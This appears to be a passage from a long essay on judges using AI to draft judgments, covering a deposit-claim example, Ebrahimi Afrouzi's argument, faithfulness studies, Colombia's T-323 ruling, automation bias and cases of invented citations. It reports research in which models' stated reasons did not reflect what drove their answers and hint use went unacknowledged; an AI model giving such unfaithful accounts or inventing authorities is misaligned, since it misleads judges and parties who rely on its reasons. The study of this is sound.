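AI drafting raises a different problem when a judgment develops the law. Lower courts follow the reasons of appeal courts, and lawyers study them sentence by sentence, whereas no other court has to follow a county court's ruling on a deposit. If a model adds a sentence to an appeal judgment because judgments of that type usually contain one, that sentence may appear to settle a point that nobody argued and the judge never considered.

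### A good paragraph with the wrong reason

Suppose the judge in the deposit claim rejects the landlord's £800 claim for the carpet because she believes the tenant, who testified that the stain was there when they moved in. The landlord has no photographs from that date. She gives the file to a language model and types only the result: nothing for the carpet, nothing for the cleaning, £150 for the blind. The model returns this paragraph about the carpet:

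> The carpet was at least ten years old when the tenancy ended. A landlord must allow for fair wear and tear, and a carpet of ordinary quality has a limited life. By that date it had no remaining value. The landlord has therefore suffered no loss, and this part of the claim fails.

Suppose a judge signs reasons drafted by AI. The law in the draft is correct, the result is the one she chose, and the carpet's age, ten years, comes from the tenant's statement, but she never decided how old the carpet was.

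The landlord now has a reason to look for the carpet invoice. If it shows that the carpet was two years old, he has a promising appeal, even though the judge's real ground would have supported the result. If he doesn't appeal, he may learn the wrong lesson, fit a new carpet for the next tenant, take no photographs and lose again. The tenant, whose honesty was in dispute, never finds out that the judge believed them.

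The mistake is hard to catch because nothing in the paragraph is obviously false. A citation checker would pass it, and so would a reader who knew only the case file. Only the judge could notice the mistake, and she would have to ask whether the paragraph gives her actual reason for the decision, not just whether it is correct. If she had typed her reason along with the result, the model would probably have used it.

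### The argument from correlations

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a machine could match a human judge word for word and still not give a valid decision. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and predicts exactly what a human judge would have written. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain arrangements of words tend to follow certain others. This is the wrong kind of answer, because Tom is asking why he ought to pay.

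According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, every data-driven AI system is in the monster's position. More data and computing power improve its predictions, but its output is still based on correlation. That output may include persuasive legal reasons, but the decision did not rest on them. Legal systems expect judges to reach the right result on the basis of a rationale, which a model cannot do.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard for a rationale is low. A judge who answers "because there is a rule" meets it, even if the rule is a bad one. The argument doesn't depend on models making mistakes, lacking consciousness or being impossible to interpret. It doesn't rule out a machine replacing an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no justification. But he accepts that, by this argument, judges in many jurisdictions are already wrong to copy automated payment orders from software.

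The argument concerns machines that decide cases. If a judge has chosen both the outcome and the grounds, the decision rests on the judge's grounds, whoever writes them up. The argument is much stronger when the tool proposes the outcome. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a human would then have to consider the case afresh to supply the missing rationale, making the machine's decision redundant.

The weak point in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is his claim that a model only correlates. When critics say that human judgments are only the product of brain chemistry, he replies that normative reasoning happens at a higher level, in conscious thought. A defender of AI could likewise say that a model predicts words at a lower level and applies rules at a higher one. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 changed its result whenever the governing law required it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that a machine's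 results can match a rule perfectly without the machine deciding because of the rule. No test of outputs can settle this, since he has already granted that the outputs could be identical.

### Why sounding like a judge may not be enough

Another argument in legal scholarship is that a text counts as a judgment only because of how someone produced it. A model can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law in a judge's voice, but a passage is a finding of fact because a judge took evidence and weighed it. On this view, without that work, the facts, evidence and legal analysis in a model's draft are all just sequences of probable words.

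On this view, the person who decides a case should also justify the decision, because each task constrains the other. Judges may not order an outcome they cannot justify in legal terms, so they must decide by standards they can later repeat in their written reasons. If someone else supplies the justification afterwards, it may only make an arbitrary decision look rational.

For the same reason, technical explanations of a model would not be a substitute for a judge's reasons. Publishing the code, or a list of how much weight each factor carried, would be like giving the landlord the court file and telling him to work out why he lost. A judge has to state the reasons in language that the parties understand.

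Taken literally, the rule that whoever decides must also justify would forbid most American federal judges from having law clerks draft their opinions. A more reasonable version would require the judge to weigh the case and settle the grounds, but let someone or something else put them into prose. This is consistent with the argument, which allows that a language model can put steps already decided into words. In the carpet paragraph, the model also chose the ground.

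### Replies from how human judges work

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks that persuasive written reasons are enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi reports that Volokh deliberately asks an AI judge only to give reasons that support its decision, not to explain how it reached that decision. In reply, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that in many disputes several results could be justified afterwards, that one of them is right partly because it was reached through a defensible process, and that choosing by correlation is not such a process.

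One objection is that human judges also write reasons that leave out what moved them. The judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes comparison, for example, were swayed by sympathy but never mentioned it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a defect in human judging does not justify using a machine that shares it. Another objection is that juries decide serious cases without giving reasons. He calls this objection powerful and sketches three possible answers without committing to any.

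A third reply is that appeal courts review the text of a judgment, not how the judge arrived at it, so they will treat identical judgments identically, whoever drafted them. However, appeal courts also defer to trial judges on facts, as the Court of Appeal did in *F, G and H*. That deference makes sense only if the judge weighed the evidence as the text describes.

A judge can adopt reasons drafted by AI as her own. This works well for points of law, because she can read the sources, agree with the draft and hold that view from then on. It works less well for findings about witnesses. Suppose a judge believed a tenant because of something she saw or heard at the hearing, but the AI's draft relies on wear and tear to the carpet. The draft cannot include her actual reason unless she supplies it. She could adopt wear and tear as a second ground if she examined the evidence of the carpet's age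 and found it convincing, but she would still have to tell the parties why she believed the tenant.

### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

If the judge supplies the grounds, the draft has to match the judge's thinking, and how the model produced it hardly matters. It matters more when the model proposes the outcome and the judge relies on its explanation. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look principled while concealing bias or arbitrary patterns.

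One common test inserts a hint about the answer into a question, then checks whether the model follows the hint and acknowledges doing so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. In the deposit file, the hint might be an email in which the landlord boasts of winning a similar case. The email could influence the model's decision without appearing in the reasons it drafts.

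A second method, used in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), compares the factors that most affect a model's answers with the factors its explanations mention. The study tested three models, found patterns of unfaithfulness, and warned that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar idea to legal authorities. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the law the model had to apply. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The model must decide whether this breaches Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it breaches Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that relies on the article it is given should normally answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

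Seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, as the prompt had told them to. Their verdicts depended on it much less consistently:

| Type of case | What the researchers changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | The treaty article or area of law | 30% to 77% |
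| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing what a US precedent had decided | The precedent's name, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

These figures overstate the problem. Two different laws can correctly lead to the same verdict, and in the precedent task the rest of the text may have been enough to find the answer. The fairest comparison is the 12 confidentiality cases in which the correct answer changed, where the verdict changed only 50% to 67% of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts will be simple mistakes, since a model that gets one of the two questions wrong also gives the same answer twice. The samples were small, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a correct citation as proof that the cited law decided the case.

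Other research is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, although this varies with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It may therefore be less faithful in routine disputes such as deposit claims, which courts are most tempted to automate, because a model may be able to guess the result without much reasoning.

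A court could test a proposed judgment without seeing inside the model. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a draft rejects the £800 claim because the carpet was ten years old, the court could change the carpet's age to one year, leave the other evidence the same, and run the case again. If the claim still fails, age was probably not what decided it. Even if the draft passes this test, a factor it doesn't mention may also have influenced the result. The paper adds that developers could use such tests in training to make models' stated reasons more faithful to how they reach their answers.

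### Two kinds of opacity

Nobody can fully trace why a language model wrote one sentence and not another. This opacity is partly technical and partly a commercial choice. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, used a closed model that produced substantial hidden reasoning, which the researchers had to pay for but never received.

The other kind of opacity is that the parties may not know that the judge used AI. A court can fix this by disclosing it in one sentence of the judgment, though this does not make the model traceable. Disclosure would be needed even if the model were perfectly traceable, because traceability does not help a landlord who does not know that the model wrote the paragraph about his carpet.

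*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people affected by a decision must be able to understand the reasons well enough to judge whether the use of power was justified. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, it proposes substitutes such as published principles and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These may suit a company that moderates millions of posts, but they are a poor fit for a court, which owes the parties reasons in their own case.

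### Colombia's T-323 ruling

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) examined a judgment that included text from ChatGPT. The mother of an autistic boy in Cartagena wanted his health insurer to waive fees for his therapy and pay for transport. She won, and the insurer appealed. On 30 January 2023 the appeal judge upheld the decision and included in his judgment four questions he had put to the free version of ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, and another was whether courts should grant claims of this kind.

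Neither side had raised the judge's use of the chatbot, but the Constitutional Court examined it because it was unsure whether the judge or the AI had made the decision. The judge said under oath that he had decided the case by traditional means and used the chatbot only to help generate text.

On 2 August 2024 the constitutional court held that the judgment was valid. It found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had set out his position, the constitutional provisions, a precedent with similar facts and his conclusion before using it. The court thus applied the distinction between drafting reasons for a chosen outcome and proposing the outcome. But the evidence that the judge had decided first was weak. The order of paragraphs in a judgment does not prove the order in which the judge thought, and the rest of the finding relied mainly on his own testimony.

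The court still criticised how he had used the tool. ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to a 2015 law that does not regulate it, and the judge had copied the error into his judgment. The court also found that printing the questions and answers was only a partial disclosure. When it tested ChatGPT, the answers varied with the context provided, such as whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student. The court ruled out asking a general chatbot how to resolve a case. It allowed descriptive questions, such as what autism is, but considered them risky and required the judge to verify the answers.

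The ruling sets twelve criteria for judges and court staff:

- transparency, responsibility and privacy
- no substitution of human reasoning, and human control
- serious verification of sources, and prevention of risks
- equality and fairness
- ethical regulation, and adherence to good practice and collective standards
- continuous monitoring and adaptation
- suitability of the tool for the task

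The court also ordered the judicial council to issue guidelines within four months. Under the minimum content the court set, AI may help with administration, managing documents, and correcting and summarising text, but it may not replace the judge's reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding. In September 2024 the council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, sent all judicial staff a summary of the ruling in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

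The court told judges to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose inputs and outputs are known but not the processing in between. This instruction is hard to apply because, read strictly, it excludes every current language model, even for the editing and summarising that the court allows.

### What judges should disclose

The Corte Constitucional requires judges who use AI to tell the parties that they have done so, explain their own qualifications for using it, describe the system's abilities and limits, justify why it was needed, and disclose what data they used and where the results appear in the decision. By contrast, the English guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. In the offshore trusts case, Judge McNall disclosed more than that guidance requires.

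The best argument for disclosure is that it exposes errors. The Constitutional Court could trace the mistake about the 2015 law to ChatGPT because the judge had printed its answers. Disclosure also gives the parties a chance to challenge what the tool contributed, which was the court's justification for transparency. A judge who must describe how they used AI may also use it more carefully.

One argument against disclosure is that judges answer for every word they sign and don't normally tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted. Disclosure could also encourage appeals about the tool instead of the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects that everyone who lost before an AI judge would appeal on the ground that the decision lacked a rationale, and some losing parties would try the same argument against a judge who had only used AI to draft. Disclosure can also bring scrutiny on the judge.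 The Colombian judge was open about using ChatGPT and had to explain himself under oath, while a colleague who pasted in the same answers without saying so might have escaped notice.

The comparison between AI and law clerks is weaker than it looks, because one model can repeat the same error across many courts, and nobody can spot this unless judges name the model they used. The risk of needless appeals is more serious, and it depends on what judges have to disclose.

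| What the judge reveals | What the loser learns | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and its version | Whether the model has known faults | Doesn't show what the judge used it for |
| The prompt | Whether the judge supplied the outcome and grounds or asked for them | May expose private doubts about a witness |
| The AI's draft | Which passages the judge kept | Invites arguments about text the judge rejected |
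| The judge's edits | How much the judge changed | A careful judge may change little in a good draft |

The prompt is the most useful of the four, because it can show who chose the grounds. Publishing it in every case would be excessive, and a judge who used AI only to correct spelling should not have to disclose anything. Where AI drafted reasons, a sensible compromise would be for the judgment to name the tool and the paragraphs it drafted, and for the court to keep the prompt and draft on file for any appeal. In the deposit claim, those records would show that the judge typed three figures and no reasons, so the point about the carpet's age must have come from the model.

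## Whether a judge who reviews an AI draft is still deciding

Nearly all courts that let judges draft with AI rely on human review as the safeguard. Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges to "trust-but-verify" and listed automation bias among the dangers, according to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as closely as the task requires. English judges are personally responsible for whatever they sign.

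A judge who signs a judgment is responsible for it, but may still have left the decision to the tool. Suppose the draft in the deposit claim had awarded the tenant £200 instead of £1,050, with equally fluent reasons. The evidence did not support £200, so a judge who would have signed either draft did not decide the claim, however carefully they polished the wording. Researchers cannot try both drafts on the same judge in the same case, but they can vary a machine's recommendations at random over many cases and measure how far people's decisions follow them.

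They have done this for risk scores and job applications, but hardly at all for legal drafts. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that careful review depends on knowing how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect. Much of that evidence does not exist, so judges have to improvise their own tests.

### How a finished draft influences a judge

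A judge with 20 minutes before the next hearing opens the deposit file and finds a finished draft that allows the landlord £150 for the blind and nothing for the carpet. Seeing the proposed figure before any evidence can cause anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes someone who would have estimated $120 unaided but settles on $135 because the AI suggested $150 first. Similarly, a judge who would have allowed £300 for the carpet might now allow £100 and feel that they had corrected the draft.

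Next the judge turns to the evidence, having already read the draft's conclusion. According to UXmatters, people who see a recommendation first pay more attention to evidence that supports it and less to evidence against it. The judge looks carefully at the tenant's photographs of worn patches because they fit the draft, but may only glance at the landlord's carpet invoice 40 pages later.

By this point the judge has perhaps eight minutes left. Accepting the draft takes only a signature, but rejecting it means writing new reasons, so the judge will act on a doubt about the carpet only if it is strong. A well-written draft also makes the judge less likely to have doubts. In the Polish exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4.1 invented a problem that was not in the case, yet the examiners said its work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

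Experience on the bench does not prevent anchoring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to it, including a 2006 study of how irrelevant numbers affect sentencing. Other people's recommendations also influenced judges long before AI. In a 1975 study of bail, judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

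Moving towards a machine's answer can also be sensible. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether the term fits and notes that people with AI help typically do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. If so, they sometimes reject advice they should have taken. A judge who drops from £300 to £100 because the draft cites a rule on wear and tear has learned something. The change is worrying only if the judge would have made it without seeing the rule.

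### Experiments on people who check a machine's answer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested something close to the review of a faulty draft in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Education experts marked students' work after seeing a score that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Some experts read that a person had given the score, and others read that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they believed the score came from an AI than if they believed it came from a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

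Reviewers were therefore less likely to correct the same mistake when it carried an AI label, but only if it hurt the student. If judges behave similarly, they would be less likely to correct a draft that wrongly denies the tenant's claim than one that is too generous. It is far from certain that they do, since a judge hears from two sides with opposite ideas of what counts as harsh.

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a hiring experiment that used the kind of test set out above. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants chose first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one race. Their choices mirrored the bias in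 the recommendations. Qualifications gave them no reason to prefer either pair, so the recommendations probably influenced them more than they would in a case with a clear answer.

Officials may also accept an AI's error despite clear evidence against it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports a single incident in which a Turkish enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents, even though the correct figure was already in the file.

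Other experiments found much less deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 study in which people predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their answers in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study from that year, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm and would have done better to defer to it more.

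### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

The best field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the arrested person on a promise to return, called a signature bond, or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, in about half of which, chosen at random, the judge saw the recommendation. The counts they publish imply these rates:

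| What the PSA recommended | Judge required cash without seeing it | Judge required cash after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Seeing the recommendation shifted the judge's decisions slightly in both directions. The judge's decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen its recommendation, and in 75.5% when the judge had. Agreement therefore rose by only about one case in 18, so the judge was still deciding.

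However, the judge misjudged people about as often with the PSA as without it. Following the PSA every time would have led to worse decisions, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. So the judge was right to override many of its harsher recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model deciding alone would have done worse than the judge.

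A trial in one county may not predict how judges behave elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which re-examines the Dane County experiment, argues that a judge's response to a score can depend on how the experiment presents it. For instance, a judge who sees scores in only half of their cases might treat them differently from one who has seen a score in every case for years.

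In other courts, overriding the algorithm has had mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of 62 bail judges in which some outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges seemed to use relevant details that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges more often jailed defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

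Judges in Virginia used a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. They were more lenient than the tool recommended towards some people because of age, marriage or employment, and gave black offenders longer sentences than it recommended. The leniency may have been mercy, but the racial pattern looks like bias that the judges added. The tool's influence on sentences also faded over time, whereas it would have grown if the judges had become more dependent on it.

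Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that risk scores have had modest effects at most. This seems right for risk scores, but it is much less reassuring about drafts. A judge who ignores a score still has the same hearing to run and the same short order to make, so disagreeing adds almost no work. A judge who disagrees with a complete draft judgment has to redo the reading and writing that the AI had already done.

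### What the trial in Pakistan did not measure

In the largest trial of judges using a language model, Mehmood and colleagues found that judges with JudgeGPT resolved more cases without a rise in appeals. Their main results do not include how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught, so they do not directly show whether the judges were still deciding. Appeals are a poor substitute for that count, since the tenant who wrongly loses £1,050 may not appeal when doing so costs money and the judgment looks convincing.

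Opinions from judges who had the tool contained more text that a detector classified as AI-written, although the increase was not statistically clear for judges with targeted training. The detector does not show whether a judge checked a paragraph before using it. To measure that, a court would have to plant known errors in practice drafts, give them to judges under normal time pressure, and count the errors that remained.

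### How many errors get through

Arithmetic can at least show what depends on the missing number. All the figures in this example are invented. A court's tool writes 10,000 draft judgments, and 3% contain a material error, meaning one that changes who wins or how much. That makes 300 bad drafts. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 180 and sign the other 120. In general,

wrong decisions signed = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

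| Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions signed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 |
| 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 60% | 180 | 120 |
| 80% | 240 | 60 |
| 95% | 285 | 15 |

Each ten-point increase in the catch rate prevents 30 wrong decisions. Whether the 120 left at a 60% catch rate is a lot depends on how often judges go wrong without AI. If unaided judges made a material error in 2% of cases, they would produce 200 wrong decisions, and reviewed drafts would do better as long as reviewers caught more than a third of the errors. If unaided judges erred in only 1% of cases, they would produce 100 wrong decisions, and reviewers would have to catch more than two-thirds of the errors to do better, so a 60% catch rate would make the court's judgments worse.

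The formula assumes that reviewers never introduce an error into a correct draft, but the evidence from Virginia and the bail courts makes that doubtful. If reviewers wrongly changed the result in 1% of the example's 9,700 correct drafts, they would add 97 errors, for a total of 217. Judges working alone at a 2% error rate would make 200. A court that measures only how often its judges change drafts cannot tell whether those changes are correct.

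Better tools may also make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who has seen 50 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next. Suppose a court reviews 10,000 drafts. If the tool's error rate fell from 3% to 2% but the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 30%, the court would sign 140 wrong decisions instead of 120. If the error rate fell to 1%, it would sign at most 100, even if nobody checked the drafts. An accurate enough tool can therefore reduce mistakes even when review is poor, but it would then be hard to claim that the judges were deciding the cases.

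No reliable figure exists for how often unaided judges get ordinary cases wrong. In Klerman and Spamann's car accident experiment, which Posner and Saran later repeated with language models, federal judges departed from the expected law about half the time, but they were working under time pressure and without clerks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of 188 real default judgments, all from debt cases in Los Angeles. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant never responds. Of the judgments audited, 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award.

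Those defects got past a court that was supposed to check the creditor's papers. The files resemble AI drafts in that someone other than the court had prepared them and nobody was arguing against them. The 4% shows that court sign-off on routine paperwork was unreliable before any language model was involved, but it should not be taken as the error rate in contested cases, where an opponent points out mistakes.

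### Lord Sales on losing the ability to check

A catch rate can also fall over a generation, as Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, argued at a conference in November 2026 (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). Junior lawyers learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and what a bad argument is by making a few. If AI does this work, a firm can become more productive this year while failing to train the people it will need in ten years.

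Lord Sales thinks judges face the same risk. If machines increasingly research, analyse and write for them, "critical faculties will atrophy". Courts would then insist that a human check every AI judgment while removing the training that teaches humans how to check, which he calls "not a sustainable model". He proposes protecting parts of legal education in which people must research, draft and reason for themselves. Firms, and perhaps the judiciary, might invest heavily in a smaller "expert cadre" able to question and control what AI produces. He accepts that this could be economically uncomfortable, with fewer lawyers overall and more money spent training some of them.

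His argument fits a warning from Birss, quoted in Lee's *Seven key insights*, that AI is an unsafe way to find an answer you "cannot recognise as correct". Today's senior judges can recognise a wrong answer because they spent decades working without these tools, but someone who starts in 2026 may not get that practice.

There is little direct evidence of deskilling among lawyers so far. In the Minnesota trial of April 2026, students who had used Gemini to learn an unfamiliar subject later wrote better memos without it, which is evidence against deskilling. But that trial covered only a few tasks, while Lord Sales is concerned with the effect over a career. The small cadre he proposes can train others and handle the hardest cases, but it cannot closely review 10,000 drafts. Ordinary judges would still do most of the checking, so they have the greatest need to keep practising without AI.

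### Judge Kralik and the reply from existing practice

Two of California's largest courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026. Judges have used the tool mainly in civil cases, though documents CalMatters obtained raise the possibility of its use in criminal cases.

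John Kralik, who retired after sixteen years on the Los Angeles County Superior Court, objected in two articles. In August, *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) raised concerns about independence, transparency and the role of human judgment. In September, in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026), he argued that a judge may use AI as a tool but must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, evaluate the law and the witnesses' credibility, and reason through and write the essential parts of the decision.

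Riff, a supervising judge, replied for the court in *Los Angeles Superior Court*, agreeing "100%" with the headline of the August article and promising that human judicial officers would always make the decisions. That promise does not address Kralik's later demand, because a judge who signs a draft after two minutes has formally made the decision but, Kralik would say, has not done the work.

A stronger reply is that clerks already routinely draft opinions for US federal judges, and few people think those judges have stopped deciding. Heavy caseloads strengthen the argument. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, a Daily Journal column defending Learned Hand, says American trial judges have to choose "between doing the job well and doing it at all". If AI drafts are forbidden, a judge with no time to write might give two lines of reasons instead of two careful pages.

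This reply defeats a rule that judges must write every word, but Kralik asks only that they write the essential parts. It also overlooks that when a clerk drafts a judgment, at least one trained person who answers to the judge has usually read the papers. If an AI tool drafts it and the judge only skims the result, perhaps nobody has read them. The judge therefore has more reason to read the key papers when the draft comes from AI than when it comes from a clerk.

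Kralik demands that the judge also write the essential parts. In the deposit claim, this might take only 50 words. The judge would write that she believed the tenant about the stain and why, and that the tenant broke the blind. The tool could add the history of the tenancy, the rules on deposits and the arithmetic. In a dispute with a thousand documents, writing the essential parts would take far longer, and the judge's own notes of the main findings and grounds might have to be enough.

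### What the public sees

The public may accept less than the "human being struggling through the difficulties of a case" that Louisiana's Judge Schlegel says people want, in a remark quoted in ABA Journal's *Letters From Our Readers*. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought a machine deciding alone was less fair than a human. When a human reviewed the machine's recommendation and kept the final say, that gap disappeared overall, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, though for some groups it closed only partly.

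This is rather worrying for litigants. If a token check earns as much trust as a thorough one, public opinion will not push courts to be thorough. Chen and colleagues measured how fair a procedure seemed but not how accurate it was, which also matters to the tenant.

### What real review would need

The judge should form a view before seeing the draft, and write down the reason as well as the result. In the deposit claim, the note might be "£150 to the landlord, because I believe the tenant about the stain". This helps because, according to UXmatters, people stay closer to their own estimate when they have to produce a figure than when they assess someone else's. A judge with a note can also see immediately where the draft differs, and has to decide which is right.

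The judge also needs each finding in the draft linked to the page that supports it. In the default judgment study, people using an AI assistant that cited its sources reviewed the average legal requirement 25.9% faster than people without it. Errors fell by up to 62% on the requirements that took the most searching. But links lead only to what the tool found, so it would be sensible for the judge to start with the losing side's submissions and check that the draft answers them.

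Enough time is the hardest condition to secure. The Pakistani judges in the trial by Mehmood and colleagues decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes a case. If a tool cuts the writing to ten minutes and the court responds by scheduling more hearings, the judge gains no time for checking. A court that wants real review has to leave judges some of the saved time, which will reduce the productivity gain it can report.

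Finally, if the court keeps the prompt and draft on file for appeals, it should add the judge's first note and every change. Court managers could use this record to look for rubber-stamping, but a judge who accepts 90% of drafts may simply agree with them. The Dane County judge, for example, agreed with the PSA in seven cases out of ten without seeing its recommendation. Withholding the draft in a random sample of cases would show how often judges reach the same result unaided.

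## What happens when a judgment contains AI errors

Suppose human review fails in the deposit claim, and the judge signs a draft that awards the tenant £1,050 but cites an invented case for the rule that a landlord must prove the damage. The rule is real, so the result is right, but the landlord looks for the case and can't find it. The judge could correct the judgment. An appeal court could confirm the order for better reasons, or set the judgment aside, which ends its legal effect. A disciplinary body could investigate the judge, and the landlord might try to sue.

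### Correction by the same judge

A judge who learns of the mistake early enough can withdraw the ruling. Julien Neals, the New Jersey federal judge who blamed an intern's use of AI, did this in July 2025. Lawyers had told him that his June ruling in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and attributed words to the law that it did not contain.

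Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025. Neals's intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

Correction is quick, costs the parties little, and works well for a wrong year or page number. It is less convincing when the authority for a whole argument does not exist. The judge has already announced a result, and may look for a real case that supports it instead of asking whether it was right. The parties can better tell whether this has happened if the court keeps the faulty version on the public record, which Wingate at first did not do.

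### FJL v TGO

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO*, decided in Johannesburg on 31 July 2026, is the fullest treatment of the problem so far. Under a 2019 divorce settlement, a father had to pay for his two children's private schooling. He stopped paying in March 2025, and in November he asked the court to let him move the children to a public school. An acting (temporary) judge refused on 4 December and ordered that the children stay where they were.

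The father applied for permission to appeal, which in South Africa normally suspends an order. On 24 March 2026 the acting judge refused permission and made the order enforceable at once, in a second judgment that contained the faulty authorities. Section 18(3) of the Superior Courts Act allows immediate enforcement only in exceptional circumstances, and only if delay would cause the winner irreparable harm and enforcement would not cause the loser irreparable harm.

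The father appealed to a bench of three judges. Shortly before the hearing in May, his lawyers filed a list of discrepancies. A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it, and the mother's lawyers agreed that it was accurate. The appeal judgment counts 11 discrepancies, although its table has 12 rows, two of which concern the same wrong reference. They are of very different kinds:

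| Kind of error | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A real case with a wrong reference | 8 | *Tyte Security Services*, decided in 2024, under the number of an unrelated case from 2021 |
| A real case with a quotation that is wrong or comes from elsewhere | 3 | Words from two other judgments, presented as a quotation from *Ntlemeza* |
| A case that does not exist | 1 | *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, cited in five paragraphs |

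The errors also hurt the mother's junior counsel, who had done nothing wrong. The acting judge had written that some of the references came from her. They had not, and the senior lawyers on both sides told the appeal court so.

In a judgment of 20 short paragraphs, Judge Wright, with whom Judge Mahosi agreed, held that the order was correct because moving the children in the middle of a school year would harm them and the father was wealthy. He wrote of the acting judge's possible use of AI, "I do not find it necessary to enter the lists". He recorded that both sides accepted that the errors had not made the order a nullity (something with no legal existence), so it could be appealed. He dismissed the appeal.

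Judge Opperman agreed with the order but wrote separately. Section 34 of the South African Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. She reasoned that the names of non-existent cases are not law, because it is essential to law that other people can find and check it. She would have held that the father's section 34 rights had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that AI generated the reasoning and a machine was the true decision-maker.

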